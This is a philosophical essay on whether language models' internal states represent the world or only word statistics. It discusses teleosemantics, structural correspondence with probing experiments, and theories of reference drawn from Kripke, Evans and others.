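### What pre-training stabilises

Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts a model a little at a time. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Poland is" and gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2 and "Gdańsk" a probability of 0.1, and the text continues with "Warsaw". The loss, which measures how badly the model did, is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. A program calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces it:

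*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*

Here *θ* is the list of parameters, *η* is the step size, and ∇*L* is the list of slopes. The slope for each possible next token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next. The slope is −0.8 for "Warsaw" and 0.1 for "Gdańsk", so the step pushes the score for "Warsaw" up eight times as hard as it pushes the score for "Gdańsk" down. The program also works backwards through the layers and adjusts the parameters that produced the state at layer 19, so that next time the state raises the probability of "Warsaw" more.

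Training differs from natural selection because models don't compete in a population and the training program calculates each change instead of relying on random variation. But teleosemantics only requires that a state exist because of what its earlier versions did. After many training steps, the Warsaw state meets this condition, since it exists because its earlier versions helped predict the right word. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore count training as a form of selection, and it also fits Shea's category of learning with feedback.

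It is harder to say what the state was selected for. Each training step compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and Poland is not part of that calculation. If the text had continued with "Kraków", the same procedure would have made "Kraków" more probable. On the simplest reading, then, the state's function is to carry information about which token comes next.

Something like this reading is most convincing for word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier programs learned, one per word. Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* (2026) applies Millikan's approach to Word2Vec, an algorithm that produces these vectors and made the arithmetic with Paris and Rome famous. Word2Vec is a clean test because it involves no attention or fine-tuning, as the announcement of Mallory's talk at Umeå University points out.

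In its most common form, Word2Vec gives each word two vectors, *w* for its role as a word and *c* for its role as a neighbour of other words. Whenever two words appear close together, training increases the product *w*·*c* of the first word's *w* and the second word's *c*. It then draws *k* other words at random and decreases the first word's product with each of them. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what this procedure aims at, and *What the Vec?* (2018) builds on their result. With enough dimensions, the products approach

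*w*·*c* = log [*p*(*w*, *c*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*c*))] − log *k*

where *p*(*w*, *c*) is how often the two words occur together, and *p*(*w*) and *p*(*c*) are how often each occurs in its own role. The first term, the pointwise mutual information, compares how often the words actually meet with how often they would meet by chance. For example, suppose that in a million pairs of neighbouring words "Warsaw" comes first in 1,000, "Poland" comes second in 2,000, and both happen in 200. Chance alone would produce 2 such pairs, so the ratio is 100. With five random words per pair, training moves the product towards log 100 − log 5, or about 3.0.

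Every quantity in the formula is a count of words. Mallory concludes that the descriptive content of an embedding consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears. He argues that the embeddings are also directive, which makes them what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations. These describe a situation and direct a response at once. A beaver's tail slap, for example, signals danger and sends other beavers diving. He adds that changes from one embedding to another mirror changes in the facts they represent, as Millikan requires of representations.

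*What the Vec?* helps explain results like the Paris and Rome arithmetic by showing that relations among co-occurrence statistics turn into additions and subtractions of vectors. An orderly arrangement of capitals is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the vectors are about cities.

Language models do far more with their vectors than Word2Vec does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a model to predict text can sometimes select for internal states about the world. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it may perform by predicting tokens. The fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital affects sentences about where the Polish parliament sits, where ambassadors to Poland live, and where a train to the Polish capital arrives. A model could memorise each sentence separately, but it would use its parameters more efficiently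 if it relied on one state for all of them. Situations can be described in vastly more ways than there are situations, so training should favour states that track the situations that sentences describe.

This argument gives a good reason to think that pre-training selects for more than sensitivity to strings of words. But sentences about Poland's capital may reflect either the city's actual status or people's shared belief about it. If everyone wrongly believed that the capital was Kraków, the most efficient state would match that belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière take their clearest evidence from models trained on board games, where fact and belief hardly differ, because a complete record of legal moves determines what is on the board. They limit the claim to some domains, and in a later post they call it more tentative than their argument from fine-tuning.

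They also suggest that a prompt can give a model a task about the world without changing its parameters. For instance, a few examples might pair colour words with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, so that success with a new word depends on the colour itself. This is less clearly selection, though, because the examples change the model's states only while they remain in the prompt, and giving the right answer does not make any of those states last.

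### Accuracy, reward and the judge

To show how fine-tuning could give states functions that involve the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the more factually accurate one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusts the model to reduce

*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)])

where *r* is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since fine-tuning began, *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model may move from where it started. If the judges choose "Warsaw" over "Kraków", each step raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second.

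Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. It must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They defend the first condition by pointing out that most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think about it because of what others have said and written. To argue that models meet the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning for accuracy. A state that persists because it helped to produce true answers has the function of tracking whatever made them true. The model need not be reliable, since a false answer can count as a failure to perform that function.

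Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content, when most of what makes these models impressive comes from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content, since simple animals have states with content and a system could produce impressive outputs without having such states.

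The reply answers Grindrod, but a harder case arises if pre-training has already produced a state that makes "Warsaw" much more probable than "Kraków". If nothing disturbs that state, fine-tuning may leave it almost unchanged, and it is unclear whether a state can gain a new function when training barely changes it. In biology, selection can maintain a trait by removing harmful mutations. Fine-tuning could maintain the Warsaw state in a similar way if training on other subjects disturbed it and questions about capitals then restored it, but only if the data contained such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a limit of this kind, since they claim content about the world only for domains where the fine-tuning emphasised accuracy. The same chatbot might therefore have states about medicine and, for a subject nobody checked, states that are only about text.

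Williams reaches a similar conclusion by asking which tasks a model performs. The two training signals define different tasks, since only fine-tuning can reward an answer for being correct. Fine-tuning could therefore give a model a task that involves the world, even though the model handles only text. If an internal state helps the model answer correctly because of how it relates to Poland, that relation could make the state about Poland. Williams calls content about the world a live empirical possibility, since someone still has to show that the relation explains the correct answers.

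*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) also starts from teleosemantics but concludes that the activation vectors of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent towards the beliefs people express in text and in their labels for a model's outputs. It adds that a system may be competent with respect to the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without representing it.

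The disagreement is largely about the judges. Suppose they all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and so prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra". Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to answer "Sydney", even if the judges were told to reward only accuracy. On every question, including the one about Poland, the reward matches the judges' beliefs, so it matches the facts only where the judges are right. The same problem arose with Dretske's bacteria, where the magnetic field corresponds to the judges' beliefs and the sediment to the facts.

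Millikan's solution to that problem was to ask what the consumer of a representation needed to succeed. If success means reward, agreement with the judges was enough, and the states represent what the judges believed. Arguing that the states represent the world requires success to mean something more than reward. For instance, a company may keep and develop a model because its answers help people, and a wrong dose of a drug does harm whatever the judges thought of it. But selection among a few whole models is much too coarse to give each internal state its own function.

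Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises the related objection that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that had to feed and flee, while language models are selected for producing adequate language and get their connection to the world from human raters. The uranium example answers only part of this objection, by showing that information can reach a thinker through other people. The objection also concerns function, since a frog goes hungry when its internal state is wrong, whether or not anyone notices.

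The view that fine-tuned states represent people's beliefs seems more plausible when people judge answers by what they already believe than when the score comes from a check on the thing itself. If a program runs the code that a model has written and rewards it for working, success depends on what the code does, not on whether a judge expects it to work. That supports content about the behaviour of programs, but not content about Poland. Robots trained on the results of their own movements offer a stronger case, since some of their states persist because they helped to move objects successfully. Training on images does not provide this advantage by itself. CLIP, a model trained to pair pictures with captions, succeeds whenever it finds the right caption, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond the match.

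A fine-tuned state might also represent something other than the usual candidates. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have partly "alien" contents, which track conditions that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human categories. For example, a state might represent that an answer is of a kind careful judges tend to accept. English has no word for this kind, which includes most true answers and some false ones.

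### Swampman and the accidental model

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree nearby into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write articles. Davidson claimed that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because it never met them, and means nothing by its words. Standard teleosemantics also implies that none of Swampman's states represents anything at all, even when Swampman steps out of the way of a car, because none of them has a history of selection. To many philosophers, this implication seems to refute the theory.

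Papineau replied in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001) that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation actually is, just as "water is H₂O" is a claim about what water actually is. People can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid with some other composition, but this does not refute the chemistry. Similarly, people's impression that an imaginary replica has thoughts shows how they ordinarily recognise thoughts, not what thoughts are. This is a good defence if teleosemantics explains actual representations better than its rivals do, but it gives no independent reason to think so.

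Shea replies that attributions of content explain how a system achieves outcomes that some process has stabilised, and at first Swampman has no such outcomes. But it soon acquires them. When Swampman eats and eating keeps it alive, the states that guided it to food start to have functions, so the counterintuitive verdict applies only for a short time.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a machine version, in which the randomly set parameters of an untrained model happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot. The two models give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the accidental one represents nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its answers successes and others failures. Papineau's reply applies here too, since such a coincidence will not happen. If a coin toss set each bit of a model with four billion 16-bit parameters, the chance of a match would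 be 1 in 2 to the power of 64 billion.

Shea's reply applies less easily to the accidental model. Swampman learns and keeps itself alive, but a model with fixed parameters may answer questions for years without doing either. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the accidental model the functions it lacks.

In their second case, a model that was only pre-trained happens to have the same parameters as one that was also fine-tuned. Both models have any content that pre-training can provide, but only the fine-tuned model has the content that depends on fine-tuning, even though no measurement of the two could reveal a difference. A researcher would need the training records as well as the parameters to know what the states represent. This requirement is inconvenient but not absurd. Davidson pointed out that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused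 it, even if a lamp could produce the same damage.

### Doing without history

Some versions of the theory avoid these results by dropping history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online post, notes that gradient descent optimised the language model, a human optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the human, but argues that a theory of meaning need not include that chain. The version it discusses allows Swampman's thoughts to have meaning. One objection is that such a theory is no longer teleosemantics, though this may be only a dispute about a name. Functions without history also make error hard to explain. If a state's function is whatever it is now disposed to do, it cannot have a function that it is unable to perform. Defining failure as unusual behaviour helps only a little, because a state that was wrong most of the time would then count as working properly.

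*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) offers a better replacement, which it calls deployment functions. A system has the function of answering factual questions if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose, whatever it was trained to do. A part's function is whatever it does that contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows about the part. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that stop cracks from spreading. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but on this proposal forming them is a function of the minerals because it contributes to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

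On this proposal, the accidental model's states can acquire content as soon as someone uses it to answer questions, and error is possible because a part can fail to make its contribution. The proposal also suits researchers studying why a model fails at its present job, which may differ from the job it was trained for. But it makes content vary with the user. The same state may have different contents when one person uses the model as an encyclopaedia and another uses it to write the spy novel in which Poland's government has fled to Gdańsk. The proposal also cannot explain how content arises, because the functions come from people's intentions, which already have content. It would make a model's states more like the "%" sign than like a frog's *R*, though this may be acceptable for artefacts.

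Ordinary copying does not raise Swampman's problem, because the copies' parameters still depend on training. When a company runs a chatbot on a thousand machines, each copy would have been different if the original's training had gone differently. The accidental model would have had the same parameters even if nobody had trained the chatbot. The copies inherit from the original's training, just as a frog's *R* gets its function from the frog's ancestors. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea of inheritance to models built by connecting an image-processing network to an existing language model whose parameters stay fixed. If the language model's states were about the world before the connection, they still are afterward.

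Other ways of reusing parameters fall between copying and accident. For instance, engineers sometimes average the parameters of two fine-tuned models. Every parameter in the merged model comes from training, but no training step tested the states the merged model produces. A state that plays the same role as one in the original models could inherit its function, but on a historical theory, a state that does something new has no content until further training or selection supplies it.

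## Content as matching structure

On structural theories of content, some internal states are about things because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Maps work the same way. A single dot on a blank sheet could stand for anywhere, but a hundred dots spaced like the towns of Wales are hard to take for anything else. Informational theories and teleosemantics instead connect internal states to things one at a time, through what each state carries information about or was selected to track.

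Shea gives a formal definition of this mirroring. Take a relation *V* among internal states and a relation *H* among external things. There is a structural correspondence between them if some function *f* assigns a thing to each state so that, for any two states *a* and *b*,

*V*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *H*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

On a map, for example, *V* might be "6.5 cm to the right of" and *H* "65 km to the east of". The dot for Cardiff is 6.5 cm to the right of the dot for Swansea, and Cardiff is 65 km east of Swansea. The two relations can be of different kinds. In a brain, "fires just before" could correspond to "is close to".

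### The map in a rat's brain

Rats seem to have a map of this second sort in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in a particular location. In a square box, one cell might fire in the top right corner and another halfway down the left side. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, and this pattern of activation is the map. The link between each cell and its place doesn't form a map by itself, because it is only a correlation between a single cell and a single place. The cells' positions don't form one either, because the cells are not laid out in the brain as the places are laid out in the box.

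When a rat rests, its place cells fire in sequences that follow routes it has taken before. They may also fire just before it sets off, in the order of the route it is about to take. Current evidence suggests that rats use these sequences for planning. If several sequences end at food and the rat follows the shortest, it will usually take a short route, because cells that activate one another in quick succession represent places that are close together.

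Shea points out that a new cell could join this map without ever responding to a place. If it had the right links to other cells, it would stand for whichever location fitted those links, just as an unlabelled dot on a map picks out a spot by its distance from London.

### Reaching the world through relations

A text-only model has no direct contact with Warsaw, so it seems to need a state that can represent the city without responding to it. One of its states might do this because of how that state relates to all the others.

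Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, defends a view of this kind. He proposes a second-order similarity, in which the vectors as a whole are organised in the way that the things are. He does not claim that the vector for "dog" itself has anything in common with dogs. As evidence, he cites programs that build bilingual dictionaries without learning from any translations. Models of different languages arrange their words so similarly that a program can match the words by lining up the two arrangements. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words.

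That does not follow. English and German speakers use their words for dogs, cars and rain in similar ways, so two arrangements that reflected only patterns of use could also match. Søgaard claims empirical support only for "weak" reference, a match with some other representation of the world, not with the world itself.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty in his 1928 critique of Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Correspondences are so easy to find that we learn almost nothing from the existence of one.

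An arbitrary assignment can pair three internal states with three Polish cities: *a* with Warsaw, *b* with Kraków and *c* with Gdańsk. Gdańsk is north of Warsaw, and Warsaw is north of Kraków. We can then define a relation *V* that holds only from *c* to *a*, from *c* to *b* and from *a* to *b*. *V* holds between two states exactly when the first state's city is north of the second's, so this is a structural correspondence. We can define a suitable *V* for any of the six ways to assign the states to the cities, and also for three planets and the relation "is larger than". Given enough states, some relation among them will match any relation we choose. Shea notes that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded, under some mapping, to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India drew its maps.

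*V* looks like a cheat because it is just a list of pairs. But allowing only more natural relations, such as distance or order in time, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the states *a*, *b* and *c* score 1, 2 and 3 along some direction in activation space. "Scores higher than" is a natural relation, and it matches the order of the three cities from south to north, as well as the order of any other three things that can be ranked. Large, irregular patterns have fewer accidental matches, but a theory would still need a reason to count some relations and exclude others.

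### Sensitivity and success

Most defenders of structural theories hold that a correspondence contributes to content only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this requirement into two questions.

Shea first asks whether later processing is sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and under some mapping their shades correspond to something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in shade. Even a relation among meaningful signals can fail this test. Shea's example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Some relation among the calls matches the order of the predators by their usual height off the ground. But a monkey that hears one call does not compare it with the others, so no relation among the calls affects its behaviour. Newman's arbitrary lists of pairs fail for the same reason.

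Williams also asks whether the system succeeds because its internal relation matches a particular external one. By chance, distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might correspond to distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those internal distances, the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies. The rat's map passes both tests. Links between place cells affect which route the rat takes, and the route is short because the links match distances on the ground.

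This version of the theory leaves room for error, because Shea allows the match to be approximate. Two place cells may activate each other in quick succession even though their places are far apart, leading the rat to take a longer route than necessary. The closest match also doesn't always determine the content. Shea imagines a case in which the links between place cells happen to match differences in light intensity better than they match distances. The cells would still represent distances, because distances explain how the rat gets to its food.

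Williams uses a language model's training history to determine what counts as success for it. A model that has only been pre-trained succeeds when it produces probable next tokens, while a model that fine-tuning has rewarded for true answers succeeds when it gives true answers.

### Colours, places and capitals

Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) looked for structural correspondences in three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. According to Williams's account, they gave the models prompts with colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and compared the activation vectors these produced with the positions of the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional system of colour coordinates. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar vectors. They found a modest but statistically significant correspondence with both methods of analysis they used.

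Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found similar structure for space and time in Llama-2 and Pythia models. Linear probes could predict the locations of places and the dates of events from the models' activation vectors. The vectors for events were ordered by date along certain directions.

These experiments show that correspondences exist, but Newman's objection makes that less impressive than it sounds. In the more recent *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), for example, a linear readout recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections from a model's internal states. On intersections held back from the fitting, it accounted for 98.8% of the variation in coordinates (*R*² = 0.988). But the same kind of readout still reached an *R*² of about 0.53 on a model with the same architecture and random parameters. Training clearly improved the map, but the untrained network already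 contained a rough one. The paper does not claim that the trained model uses this map, and its evidence that the model uses spatial information comes from a separate mechanism, which it calls a goal compass.

As evidence of sensitivity, Williams cites the experiment in which Merullo and colleagues took the vector that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to the states for other countries. Often this only moved the right city up the list of likely words, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. The method failed less often on some other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense.

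This shows that the model's output depends on a displacement in activation space, and that the same displacement works for many countries. It does not show that the model responds to a relation between two of its states. To conclude that, Williams has to assume that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" and then applies it to "Poland". He calls this assumption somewhat speculative, and it is not obvious which part of the network would compare the two states.

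Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether success depends on the match. They trained probes to read a city's coordinates from the activation vectors of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Then they pushed the vectors towards or away from the values that the probes associated with the city's true location. Pushing them away from those values made the models much worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of", while pushing them towards those values helped only a little.

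Williams has two reservations. Neither model was fine-tuned on human feedback, so by his standard Chen and colleagues should have measured how probable the answers were as text, not how often they were true. They also tested only the match with geography, not the match with patterns in how people use place names. Pushing a vector away from its usual position may also damage other information in it. The opposite push would then be expected to have a weak effect, since a vector that already works well leaves little room for improvement.

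Later experiments have tested sensitivity more directly. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used probes to find a three-dimensional subspace in which each object that a text mentions has a position. They then moved objects within this subspace just before the model answered. The answer changed to fit the new arrangement in 446 of 600 cases, or 74.3%. The rate varied greatly with the relation:

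| New position | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

If the model answered by using a three-dimensional map, moving an object backwards should work about as well as moving it upwards. The near-total failure for "behind" suggests that the model makes little use of that end of the third dimension. Some of the successes may also have a simpler explanation, because a vector added just before the answer could make the word "above" more likely without moving anything on a map.

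*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that models made weaker use of their spatial representations. Probes recovered spatial variables from the models' middle layers with an *R*² of at most 0.37 to 0.40, far below the figure for Manhattan. Copying activations from one run of a model into another did shift the second run's answers towards the arrangement in the first. But the spatial states were fragile, and different kinds of spatial task mostly depended on different states. The paper calls them "weakly integrated into decision-making". A rat can use the same place cells to plan routes from many starting points, but researchers have not found anything as general in these models.

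### Language as a middle term

The correspondence that a model exploits may be with language rather than with the world. If people use the names of similar colours in similar contexts, states that match how the names are used will also match the colours, but only as a side effect. Williams regards this explanation as the main rival to the claim that the states represent colours, and recent work describes a precise mechanism for it.

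In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) try to explain why language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. They start with word embeddings, where the inner product of two words' vectors approaches the words' pointwise mutual information. In ordinary text, this measure depends almost entirely on how far apart two months are in the calendar. For example, after adjusting for how common each word is, March and April occur together about as often as August and September.

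Points evenly spaced on a circle have exactly this property. If month number *n* has the coordinates (*a* cos 30*n*°, *a* sin 30*n*°), the product of two months' vectors is

*a*² cos 30*d*°

where *d* is the number of months between them. The product is about 0.87*a*² for neighbouring months, 0 for months a quarter of a year apart, and −*a*² for months half a year apart. Karkada and colleagues prove that embeddings trained on statistics of this kind will have such coordinates, along with smaller ones that add ripples to the circle. The same reasoning produces a curved line for historical years. For the 48 contiguous US states, where they had to calculate the result numerically, it produces something like a map. The predictions fit the internal states of large language models as well as word embeddings.

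The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues removed every count of two months occurring together from the statistics of English Wikipedia. Other words supplied the missing information. For instance, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Words unrelated to the seasons, such as the numbers from one to seventeen, could not restore the circle.

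Word counts alone would therefore produce an orderly circle of months. But the counts have this pattern because of the seasons. People write about skiing and December together because December is the time for skiing. Karkada and colleagues' theory treats the time of year as a hidden variable that influences which words people use. Since the text matches the calendar, the model's states match the calendar as well as the text.

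Language models also appear to use the circle. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which models use circular arrangements to answer questions such as which month is five months after November. This is good evidence that the models are sensitive to the internal relation. But it doesn't show whether the circle is about the calendar or the text, because a correct answer both matches the calendar and continues the sentence as most writers would.

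*World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies the rival explanation to Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets. Static embeddings, such as Word2Vec's, predicted the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died, and so reproduced much of the evidence for maps and timelines in language models. Static embeddings with one vector for each Wikipedia entry, which kept people or places with the same name separate, did as well as Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

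The language models did better in some comparisons, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Their advantage was much smaller at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Vocabulary would produce this pattern. Texts about two Polish towns share references to the Polish language and institutions, which help locate both towns in Poland but give little indication of which is further north. A real map would be most useful for the finer ordering, where the models improved least. This considerably weakens the evidence from probes, though models may still have more accurate maps that these datasets do not reveal.

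Williams proposes an experiment that could separate the two explanations. In text, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust a layer's geometry to fit the actual capitals better, separately adjust it to fit the more common word pairs, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance. For a model with only pre-training, better performance would mean giving higher probability to the words people actually write.

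Under that standard, a model trained only to predict text could in principle represent the world rather than word statistics. Williams describes a model that must continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a state that matches the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. The match with the world would then explain its success at predicting the text. The experiment would have to show whether any model works this way.

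### Can relations alone settle content?

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) makes the bolder claim that relations inside a network can determine what its units represent without any outside interpretation. The motivation comes from consciousness. A brain state of seeing a red square could not equally well be one of seeing a green triangle, whereas the same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig measures ambiguity as *H*(*I* | *R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* that remains once the representation *R* is known. He argues that if the relations within a network reduce this uncertainty to zero, they determine the content.

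Lässig's experiments used small networks that classify images of handwritten digits, with one output unit for each digit. Each output unit has 50 weights, the strengths of its connections to the layer below. Lässig calculated how similar each unit's weights were to every other unit's and then shuffled the units. A program tried all 3,628,800 orders to find the one whose similarities best fitted a reference table. It identified every unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off some units at random during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38%, where guessing would give 10%.

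This partly answers Newman. Lässig chose the internal relation in advance, so he could not invent one to suit the result. In the dropout networks, the correct order also stood out clearly from the others. But with only two units, the program did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in either order.

However, the networks trained with and without dropout were almost equally good at recognising digits. If a unit's content depended on how well the similarities singled out its digit, most units in the networks trained without dropout would have ambiguous content, even though those networks performed almost as well. Lässig concludes that ambiguity is largely independent of performance. This is a reason to doubt that he is measuring content, if content is supposed to explain why a system succeeds.

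The reference table is a bigger problem. Lässig made it by averaging the similarities in five networks whose units already had known labels. The program can therefore show that a shuffled unit has the same position in its network as the "seven" units do in the other five. To conclude that the shuffled unit is about sevens, we must also assume that those units are, and the similarities do not establish that.

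Lässig anticipates the complaint that his program is an outside interpreter. He replies that it discovers a pattern instead of imposing one, since the same pattern appears in networks with different architectures. The program does discover the pattern, but the connection between the pattern and sevens still comes from the labels. He also grants that his measure of ambiguity assumes a context, such as the kind of data a network was trained on, and suggests that a more general decoder could infer the context too. One of his decoders correctly distinguished dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothes 99.8% of the time. But it had only two options, and it had learned the difference from networks whose training data was known.

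His second experiment, on the networks' input units, makes the gap between decoding and aboutness clearer. Each input unit receives the brightness of one pixel. A decoder used the similarities among these units' weights to predict how far each unit's pixel was from the centre of the image, with an *R*² of 0.844 for networks trained without dropout and 0.695 for networks trained with it. Suppose someone had rearranged the pixels of every training image in the same way, so that pixels from the centre ended up at the edges. These networks have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so they would learn to classify the scrambled digits just as well, and the similarities among their input units would follow the same pattern as before. The decoder would then predict that a unit's pixel was near the centre when it was at the edge.

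## Content from speakers and from interpreters

In Lässig's experiments, the people who had labelled the digits supplied the link between a network's units and sevens. On two further views, people outside the model also help give it content. A model's word "Warsaw" might be about Warsaw because the model learned it from people who use it for the city. Or a state inside the model might be about Warsaw because describing it that way helps someone explain what the model does.

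### How a name gets its bearer

On an older theory, a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions that a speaker associates with it. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that speakers often have no description that fits only one person. Someone may know of Richard Feynman only that he was a famous physicist, which is true of many people, and still be talking about Feynman.

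Kripke proposed that a name starts with something like a baptism. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and others learn it from them, so a chain of uses links the latest speaker to the baby. Each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't intend this, so they start a new chain.

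This account is attractive for models that only have access to text because it lets later speakers use a name to refer to something they have had no contact with, even if they are wrong about almost everything they say about it. If a model on the chain writes that Warsaw lies on the Baltic, it has made a false claim about Warsaw rather than a true one about Gdańsk.

Gareth Evans agreed that descriptions need not fit a name's bearer, but he thought Kripke's chains could not explain how names sometimes change bearers by accident. In 1973 he suggested that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, even if some of that information is false. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) he distinguished a name's producers, who can recognise its bearer and gather new information about it, from its consumers, who rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive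 today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but can still use it to refer to him. Millikan uses "consumer" differently, for the mechanisms that use a signal.

### Giving a model's words a history

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply these ideas to AI. They think content depends largely on a system's surroundings and history, so researchers who interpret networks often look for it in the wrong place. Similarly, examining a banknote's threads wouldn't reveal why it is valuable, because its value depends on what people do with it.

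Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a poor credit score. Nothing in its history looks like a baptism, and it has no intention of using a term as others do. They reply that baptisms and intentions are the human version of a more general pattern. Here, training takes the place of the baptism. Programmers label past borrowers "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function rewards outputs that match the labels. The outputs are about being high risk because training measured them against that property. Borrowing from Evans, they add that SmartCredit can refer to Lucie herself if she is the dominant source of the information in her file.

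The proposal leaves a lot open, as they acknowledge. Suppose a programmer called Pat labels three borrowers, A, B and C, as "high risk" even though they repaid their loans. The only property shared by all the cases labelled "high risk" is then that of being either high risk or one of those three people. SmartCredit's outputs are about either that odd property or the one Pat had in mind, being high risk. If Pat's intention determines which, the outputs get their content from a thought that already had content.

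The choice of scoring function may matter too. If the program gives a high-risk borrower a probability *p* of being high risk, two common penalties are (1 − *p*)² and −log *p*. When *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the first penalty rises by less than 2%, while the second rises by half. Training with the second therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that SmartCredit makes many such mistakes about bitcoin speculators. Depending on the details of the theory, SmartCredit's outputs might then be about being high risk, or about being either a bitcoin speculator or high risk.

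Cappelen and Dever choose between theories of content by asking which one would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. The answer can depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply to a bank for loans and whether it lends to them. So although Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke, their theory, unlike his, makes content depend partly on interpreters' interests.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the same tradition to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They answer the worry that a model receives only the forms of words by noting that the words in its training text also have histories of use that connect them to things. On this view, the octopus on the undersea cable could refer to coconuts without knowing what they look like, because its word "coconut" comes from islanders who used it for coconuts.

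### Meaningful words without a meaningful mind

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model internal states about the world, but thinks its outputs can be meaningful anyway, because their words belong to an existing language. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has not used the sentence, since its path has nothing to do with how people use those words, whereas a language model's output depends almost entirely on how people use words.

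Kripke's requirement of an intention is a problem for this argument because it seems to bring mental content back in. Grindrod replies, drawing on the philosopher Emma Borg, that speakers' intentions may have been necessary to set up a linguistic convention without being necessary every time someone follows it. Grindrod then shows how two existing theories could do without such intentions.

The first is a version of Evans's theory without his requirement that a speaker intend to take part in a naming practice. On this version, models are only consumers of names, never producers, because they have no direct dealings with the people or things named. As evidence that models have absorbed the relevant practices, Grindrod cites studies in which pre-trained models did well at classifying names as those of people, places or organisations.

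The second theory is Millikan's account of language. On this account, a form of words survives because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and each new use inherits its function from that history. Statements, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, even though some fail to. Grindrod thinks the functions of words explain a language model's choices, because the model has analysed so much usage. A program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one also reproduces words, but in Grindrod's view it is too crude for their functions to explain its choices.

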